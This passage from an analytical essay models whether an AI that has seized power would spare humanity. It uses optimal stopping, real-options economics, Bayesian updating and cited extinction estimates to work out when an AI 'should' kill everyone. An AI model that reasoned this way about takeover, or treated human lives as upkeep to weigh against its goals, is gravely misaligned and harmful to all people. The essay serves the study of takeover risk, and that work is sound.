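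John Clark Levin expects a takeover to go much worse. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If takeovers account for the first two outcomes and the second kills half of humanity on average, the expected death toll after a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%, which is the figure he gives.

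| | Chance of extinction after a takeover | Deaths after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |
| Levin | About 78%, including a tiny remnant | About 89% of people on average |
| Christiano | No figure | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
| Soares | No figure | Expects nearly everyone to die |

Levin and Greenblatt disagree partly about whether an AI could kill billions of people and then leave the rest alone. Levin thinks people would fight desperately if the oceans were about to boil. They might win, or the AI might decide to exterminate them to end the threat. For only some people to die, the AI would also have to care enough about keeping people alive to avoid a simpler, deadlier takeover, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. Levin compares humanity to a hospital system in a pandemic, which keeps deaths low until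 it is overwhelmed, and then they rise suddenly. He also points out that plane crashes that kill anyone often kill everyone, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only half of the passengers.

The comparison with plane crashes is the weakest of these, because an AI, unlike a plane, could choose whom to kill and stop once it had killed enough people to be safe. But Levin's point about resistance is relevant to upkeep, because treating people as unimportant would make them more dangerous. An AI that let its industry harm them would therefore need many more guards than one that left them comfortable.

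Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it share their goals completely. He also counts more outcomes as death than the others do, including one in which the AI scans people's brains and sells the scans to aliens, so part of their disagreement is about what counts as survival.

Greenblatt attributes the AI's small motive to keep people alive to concern for them and payment from others, not to option value. Adding option value could help only in the 15% of cases where he thinks the AI has no such motive. If it supplied a motive in a third of those cases, and that motive was enough as often as the others, the chance that most people survived the AI's industrial expansion would rise by about four percentage points. It would do less to prevent deaths during a takeover, when the AI hasn't yet secured its power and people can harm it most.

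One participant in the discussion of the notes brought up option value, but as a reason to upload people instead of keeping them alive. He argued that the AI could sell a stored solar system's worth of people to more kinds of buyers, and could rebuild the original later for anyone who wanted it. Greenblatt answered that some buyers might want the AI not to do anything to people that they considered as bad as death.

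## When does waiting stop being worth it?

In the earlier example, the AI spared people for a century, learned whether it needed them, and then made its final decision. But an AI that still had no answer after a century could wait for another, and then another. It would have to decide when to stop waiting, much as someone looking for a lost ring has to decide when to give up. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

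*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter in Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, gives the example of proofreading a book. Suppose a publisher expects ten misprints, each reading catches half of the remaining misprints, and another reading is as much trouble as leaving one misprint in the book. The first reading should catch 5 misprints, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. The publisher should therefore stop after three readings, even though, on the chapter's assumptions, there is a 71% chance that at least one misprint remains.

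An AI can use the same reasoning to decide how long to go on looking for a use for humans. It should spare them for another period if

chance that a need exists × chance of finding it this period × net gain > upkeep this period.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it has an undiscovered need for humans. If the need exists, the AI has a 0.2 chance of discovering it in each period. The net gain from discovering it is 30, as in the earlier example, and upkeep is 1 per period. The average gain in the first period is 0.3 × 0.2 × 30, or 1.8, which is more than the upkeep, so the AI should wait.

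If it finds nothing, it should lower its estimate, because a barren period is more likely if there is nothing to find. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new estimate is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.255.

The 0.8 is the chance of missing a need if one exists, and the 0.7 is the chance that none exists. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

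| Barren periods so far | Chance that a need exists | Average gain from one more period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.90 |

If the AI has found no use for people after four periods, the expected benefit of waiting another period is less than the upkeep of 1, so its best choice is to kill everyone. At the outset, the whole plan is worth about 1.6 to the AI, and there is an 18% chance that it will find a use for people within the four periods. If it doesn't, there is a 15% chance that a use exists and the AI missed it. The AI does best to accept that risk, just as a publisher should accept a few misprints when more proofreading isn't worthwhile.

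The calculation doesn't depend on the length of a period. If the AI did its research quickly enough for these figures to apply to a week, people would have four weeks.

*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms racing to develop an innovation without knowing how hard it is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, spend less on research, and may leave the race. An AI might also give up gradually, keeping fewer people after each period without success, if that reduced upkeep.

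### What lower upkeep achieves

If upkeep is 0.1 instead of 1, the AI should stop waiting after fifteen periods of finding nothing. At 0.01 it should stop after twenty-five, and at a billionth after ninety-eight. Each tenfold reduction adds about ten periods because the odds that a need exists fall by a fifth every time the AI finds nothing. With no upkeep, the AI never has to stop, because its estimate of those odds approaches zero but never reaches it.

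So even if the tiny published estimates of upkeep are right, they imply that the AI would keep humans alive for longer, but not necessarily forever. The wait also depends on how fast the AI learns. If the chance of discovery is 0.001 per period and upkeep is also 0.001, the AI should wait for about 2,500 periods. An AI that learns slowly gains less from each period, but each period without a discovery is also weaker evidence that humans have no use. Humans would therefore survive longest under an AI that used almost no resources to keep them alive and learned slowly whether they were useful.

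This rule accounts for only one period at a time. Ferguson's chapter shows that looking one period ahead is usually enough if the problem is "monotone", which means that once the next period isn't worth waiting for, no later period will be either, whatever happens. The example meets this condition because every period that yields nothing lowers the estimate and nothing else changes.

Looking only one step ahead fails if the AI's ability to learn improves later. Suppose the AI has to spend the first century building computers and can't discover anything about humans until the second, when it has a 90% chance of finding any need that exists. If it looks one century ahead, it will expect upkeep of 1 and no gain, and kill everyone. If it looks two centuries ahead, it will expect a gain of 0.3 × 0.9 × 30, or 8.1, for upkeep of 2. Turchin has this situation in mind when he advises the AI to leave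 the question until it has a galaxy's worth of computers. The chapter shows that an agent that looks one step ahead may stop too early but never continues too long.

### How much better must killing be?

In the search example, the AI's estimate keeps falling until it finds something. In practice, the apparent usefulness of humans could rise and fall many times, as prices do. Economists have worked out how long a firm should wait in that situation.

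In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) calculates when a firm should build the widget factory described earlier. The factory costs $800, and the price of a widget, now $100, will settle at either $150 or $50 next year, with equal probability. Building now brings an average profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so the firm should wait. It should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642.

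McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose value never stops changing. One of their examples is a government deciding whether to build a canal that would damage Everglades National Park beyond repair. They found that the government should wait until the canal's benefits exceed, by a certain margin, the value of everything it would give up. Under reasonable assumptions, the benefits may have to be twice that value.

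Pindyck gives the rule as a formula. If a project takes *I* to carry out, the firm should go ahead when the project's value reaches

*V*\* = *I* × β ÷ (β − 1),

where

β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √([(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²).

Here *r* is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value varies from year to year, and δ is the yearly loss from not having the project, as a share of its value. If *r* and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ is 30%, the firm should wait until the project is worth 2.8 times its cost, but if σ is 10%, 1.4 times is enough. Doubling δ to 8% with σ at 20% also reduces the multiple to 1.4. If δ is zero, the firm should never go ahead, because it loses nothing by waiting.

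For an AI, killing humanity corresponds to building the canal, and δ corresponds to the upkeep and delay it bears while waiting. McDonald and Siegel apply the same formula to scrapping a project, which is an even closer parallel. An AI whose estimates still varied a lot should kill people only when this was clearly better than keeping them. As it learned more, its estimates would vary less and the margin it required would shrink. Once it had nothing left to learn about humans, it would kill them as soon as this was even slightly better than keeping them.

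McDonald and Siegel also consider opportunities that can become worthless at any moment, such as a new product that a competitor may make obsolete. They show that this risk affects the decision in the same way as a higher interest rate, so a 3% chance per year that the opportunity disappears is equivalent to adding three percentage points to the rate. The chance to use humans later is such an opportunity, because the AI might invent something better. An AI that expects to invent good substitutes soon should therefore give less weight to later uses for humans, as though it were impatient.

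### Danger and the early period

So far we have assumed that the AI loses only upkeep by waiting. In the original example, sparing people for a century was worth 2 to the AI. If they could cause it a loss of 1,000, a 0.2% risk of that loss would cancel the gain, and at any higher risk the AI would do better by its own goals to kill them.

Repeated waiting makes the AI less tolerant of a steady risk, because the risk recurs every period while the chance of finding a use for people falls. In the search example, a 0.05% chance per period of losing 1,000 has the same effect as adding 0.5 to upkeep, so the AI should stop waiting after two unsuccessful periods instead of four. If the risk is above 0.08% per period, it shouldn't wait at all.

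However, the danger would probably be highest just after a takeover, when people would still have weapons, laboratories and some knowledge of how to build a rival AI. Upkeep would also be highest then, because the AI might have few guards and a single planet, and a month's delay would hold back all of its later growth. But the AI would also know least at that point, so it would have the most to gain from keeping its options open.

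Which of these matters more depends on how quickly the danger passes. Suppose people have a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 in the first period and can do nothing afterwards. Keeping them alive is then worth −0.2 in the first period but about 0.8 in total over the next three, so the AI should do it. The same holds as long as the first period's risk is below about 0.16%. An AI that considers only the next period would kill everyone at any risk above about 0.08%. The first period is therefore the most dangerous for people partly because the AI may ignore the value of the later ones.

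Turchin calls an AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent a "Young AI", and considers it the most dangerous kind. It understands little, faces pressure from competitors, and may have people trying to stop it. Pindyck notes that firms in a similar position, such as those that must move before a competitor does, can't always wait. Irreversibility matters less to their decision when they have less time and lose more by delaying.

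Turchin thinks the fear of being in a simulation would also hold a Young AI back. Young AIs are simpler to simulate than mature ones, and he expects whoever runs simulations to be more interested in their behaviour. So an AI is most likely to be in a test of how it treats people when it is young, which is also when it is most tempted to kill them. This fear could protect people, but only from an AI that takes the possibility of being in a simulation seriously and cares what happens to it there.

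Growth could also make an AI more cautious. Another problem in Ferguson's chapter concerns a burglar who loses all his earlier takings if he is caught. If he has a 10% chance of being caught each time, he should retire once he has accumulated nine times his average haul, because beyond that point his expected loss from another burglary exceeds his expected gain. An AI that owned a galaxy would face the same problem if people could still destroy everything it had. The danger matters less as an AI grows only if the share of its property that people could threaten shrinks faster than the property grows. This seems likely if humans are confined to one planet, but much less likely if they travel with the AI as a repair crew.

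### What would end the waiting

Several events could put an end to the value of waiting, each by changing a different part of the rule.

| Event | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The AI's goals settle | It is no longer possible that the AI will come to want humans for their own sake |
| Research on humans is exhausted | The chance of a discovery falls to zero |
| A good substitute is ready | The net gain falls to whatever living people add to the substitute |
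| No buyer for humans remains likely | The chance that a need exists falls |
| A rival makes delay dangerous | Upkeep rises |

These events could happen at very different times. The AI's goals might settle before it took over. Research might take years or centuries. The prospect of selling humans to aliens could last longest, since on the "grabby aliens" model an AI might not meet any for hundreds of millions of years. As its ships crossed more empty space, the AI would think it less likely that there were any aliens to meet, just as it lowered its estimate after each barren period in the search example.

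None of the first four events would necessarily be decisive by itself. An AI with settled goals might still be unsure what it needs to achieve them, and one with perfect brain scans might still hope to sell living people. People would be safe as long as the remaining reasons to keep them alive together outweighed the upkeep. But a dangerous enough rival could make all these reasons insufficient at once.

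A new substitute could also prolong the wait at first. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) considers an investor who can build either a small power station or a large one. When the two look about equally good, the investor should wait to see which turns out better, even if it would be right to build at once with only one option available. Similarly, an AI that was ready to kill everyone might realise that it could instead move ten thousand people into a sealed colony. If it couldn't tell which plan was better, it would have a reason to leave everyone alone while it found out.

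Rival AIs can also work in people's favour. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models several superintelligent AIs that each control a territory and want the zinc its people produce. An AI can seize everything or regularly take a smaller share. If it seizes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory. For example, seizing everything might bring in 10 at once and 1 in each later period, while taking a share brings in 4 every period. The AI then does better by taking a share if it values the next period at more than two thirds of the present one.

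Competition between AIs could give each one a reason to spare people for what they already produce, which doesn't depend on the AI learning anything. But this holds only if the rivals want human workers. If they are racing to build factories that need no people, none of them has a reason to attract people from the others, and each has a reason to stop using resources on the people it has.

### Does keeping humans pay at every later date?

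Turchin claims that waiting never stops being worth it. He accepts that humans will become less useful to the AI as it grows, but argues that the gain from killing them will also shrink and will always be smaller than their usefulness. For an AI that has colonised half the galaxy, the Earth is neither a valuable source of atoms nor a threat.

He adds up the benefits of satisfying whoever may be running a simulation, honouring acausal deals, and putting humans to any other use. He then subtracts the benefits of removing the human threat for good and using people's atoms and habitat. He says the total must stay above zero throughout the AI's existence, and suggests that humans may be worth 1% of all the resources available to it. That figure would settle the matter if it were right, but he doesn't derive it. He also concludes only that the AI will want to keep *some* humans alive.

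Whether the total stays above zero depends on how fast the expected benefit and the upkeep shrink. In the search example, the odds of an undiscovered need fall by a fifth in each period in which the search finds nothing. If upkeep starts at 1 and also falls by a fifth each period, the AI never has a reason to stop. If upkeep falls by only a tenth, the AI should stop after eight periods. Turchin doesn't estimate either rate.

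Some of the burdens of keeping humans alive would shrink a great deal. Delay matters much less once the AI's ships have left, and people are less of a threat once it has settled other stars. But people wouldn't use less material and sunlight just because the AI owned more of both. Turchin allows each person ten tonnes of habitat, and an AI that only wants paperclips could make the same number from that material whether it owned one planet or a billion. People would use a smaller share of its wealth as it grew, but that matters only to an AI that values extra resources less as it gets richer.

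Even humanity's share of the AI's resources can't shrink forever. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that only the available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit a superintelligence's resources in the long run. Once the AI had taken everything it could reach, the share would stop falling. If it had also finished learning, it would have no chance of discovering a new use for people. Waiting would then gain the AI nothing, and keeping humans alive would still take some resources. The total could stay positive only because of the simulators, the deals, or some use for humans that the AI already knew about, none of which is option value.

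Turchin's claim also fits badly with his advice to postpone irreversible acts until the AI has finished improving itself or completed its model of the universe, because he gives the AI no reason to keep waiting after that. One defender of "preserve progenitors", the policy of sparing one's makers in case aliens are watching, makes a more modest claim. That writer says the policy offers at best a temporary reprieve, and that nobody knows when an AI would have no further use for humanity or what would happen then.

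### When a reprieve becomes permanent

People might survive indefinitely if killing them took more resources than it saved. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even an AI with no feelings about humanity would destroy it in the course of its other work. That argument is strong for an AI that is expanding across the Earth, but weaker for one that has left people a corner of the Solar System and moved on, because it might have to send machines back to kill them.

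Suppose killing people would take 5 units of resources and keeping them alive takes 0.01 units per century. A perfectly patient AI would recover the 5 units after 50,000 years, so it would do better to kill people if it expects to last much longer than that. An AI that values each century 1% less than the one before would value all the future savings at only about 1 unit, so it would do better to leave people alone. Impatience would therefore protect people at this later stage, even though it puts them in danger at the start.

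People could also benefit from things the AI had already done for them. Economists call effects that outlast their causes hysteresis. Pindyck's example is foreign companies that entered the United States market when the dollar was strong and stayed after it weakened, because they had already made the investment needed to enter.

An AI might similarly need human workers for a few decades and spend 20 units of resources building shelters for them. It would not have built the shelters just for uses it might discover later, because those were worth at most 0.3 × 30, or 9 units, even with no upkeep. But once the shelters existed and upkeep had fallen to 0.01, it should keep people alive through another twenty-five periods without finding a use for them. A temporary use for humans could therefore greatly extend their survival, especially if it covered the early period, when sparing them takes the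 most resources.

The most dependable reasons for an AI to keep humans alive permanently are those that still hold however much it learns. An AI that could never be sure its machines were reliable might always want people to repair them. One that had bound itself to leave people alone could no longer choose to kill them. In Thompson's model, a patient AI leaves people enough to keep producing even if it has no rivals, because seizing everything would reduce what it could take later. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. But he assumes that people's output will always be worth having, and an AI that could produce more with the same land and sunlight would have no reason to keep taxing them.

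For people alive at the time of a takeover, a temporary reprieve might be little different from a permanent one. If a period in the search example is a century, the AI kills everyone after 400 years. By then, anyone it had spared at the takeover would have died of old age unless it had extended their lives, and the victims would be their descendants. But if the AI learns everything it wants to know about humans in its first year, under the same rule it kills the present population at the end of that year.
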